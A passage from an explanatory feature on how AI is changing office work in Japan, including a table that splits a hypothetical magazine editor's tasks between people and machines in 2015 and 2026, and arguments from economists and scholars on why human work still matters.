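A labour shortage may keep Japanese clerks in work without protecting their pay. Tomohiro Inoue, an economist at Komazawa University, expected some displaced office workers to move into hands-on jobs such as care and nursery work, where wages are low and partly set by government rules. He called for large pay rises in those jobs. He expected creative work to remain too, but thought only a talented minority could make a living from directing AI.

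### A magazine editor's job, sorted twice

The table divides an imaginary magazine editor's job into tasks. Since Mogi's own list is unconfirmed, the 2015 column follows the bottlenecks that Frey and Osborne described. It lists fact-checking as work for people because Arai held that machines couldn't understand meaning. The 2026 column is a judgement based on the evidence above and on interviews in *Works*.

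| Task | In 2015 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging meetings and typing up interviews | Machine | Machine |
| Finding background material | Machine | Machine, with a person checking |
| Proposing story ideas | Person | Both |
| Writing headlines and first drafts | Person | Machine drafts, person revises |
| Checking facts | Person | Both, with a person answerable |
| Choosing which story to run | Person | Person, for now |
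| Persuading a reluctant source to talk | Person | Person |
| Visiting the scene | Person | Person |

Most of the changes are in the middle of the table. A model can propose thirty stories in seconds, but a rival editor with a similar prompt may get many of the same ones. Drafting is harder to place because it has changed quickly. The programmer Ryo Shimizu used ChatGPT to outline and draft an 80,000-character book, but by early 2024 he reported having rewritten almost all of it. Models have improved since, so an editor may have less to rewrite now.

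Fact-checking now needs both people and AI. Daisuke Furuta, who runs the Japan Fact-check Center, said that checkers used to spot fake images by looking at fingers, hair and teeth, but would now need AI to detect what the eye can't. He still wanted a person to compare several sources and consider who had a motive to hide something. The main evidence for leaving the choice of story to the editor is the TASTE result, which comes from another field and from a model that newer ones have surpassed.

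In 2015 the editor would have kept six of the eight tasks, but now only three remain entirely human. An editor who is good at those three could handle more magazines, so a publisher might need fewer editors even though no machine can do the whole job. Beginners may suffer most, because many of them learn the trade by transcribing interviews and looking things up. Kumiko Muto, a researcher at Recruit's institute, warned that companies might have to redesign career development if AI took over such groundwork.

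### Reasons to train anyway

The best defence of Mogi's advice is that people sometimes value work because a person did it, even if a machine could do it better. Shogi software is stronger than any human player, but the public still follows the champion Sota Fujii, who trains with AI, because they want to see what a person can do. The same preference could protect the jobs of novelists, teachers and carers, provided customers know who did the work and will pay extra for a human. It protects fewer jobs where customers care only about the result, and shogi itself supports very few professionals.

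Other skills, such as vocabulary in Mogi's 2025 book, help people use AI. Arai writes her papers in English herself and then asks ChatGPT to make them sound natural, which is safe because she can tell whether it has changed the meaning. In the early days of ChatGPT, she guessed that less than 5% of the population could do this.

Work also has a value apart from what it produces. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a constitutional scholar at Keio University, cited a 1975 ruling in which Japan's Supreme Court described an occupation as a place for people to fulfil their individuality. He inferred that income alone, such as payment for supplying data to AI companies, wouldn't satisfy the right to work. His argument gives governments a reason to protect meaningful jobs, whereas Mogi leaves the effort to the individual.

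The residents of Aoi Care have no jobs to protect. They sew cleaning cloths that a factory could make for less, and the staff thread the needles in advance. Ishikawa said there was evidence that older people with a role lose their mental abilities more slowly.
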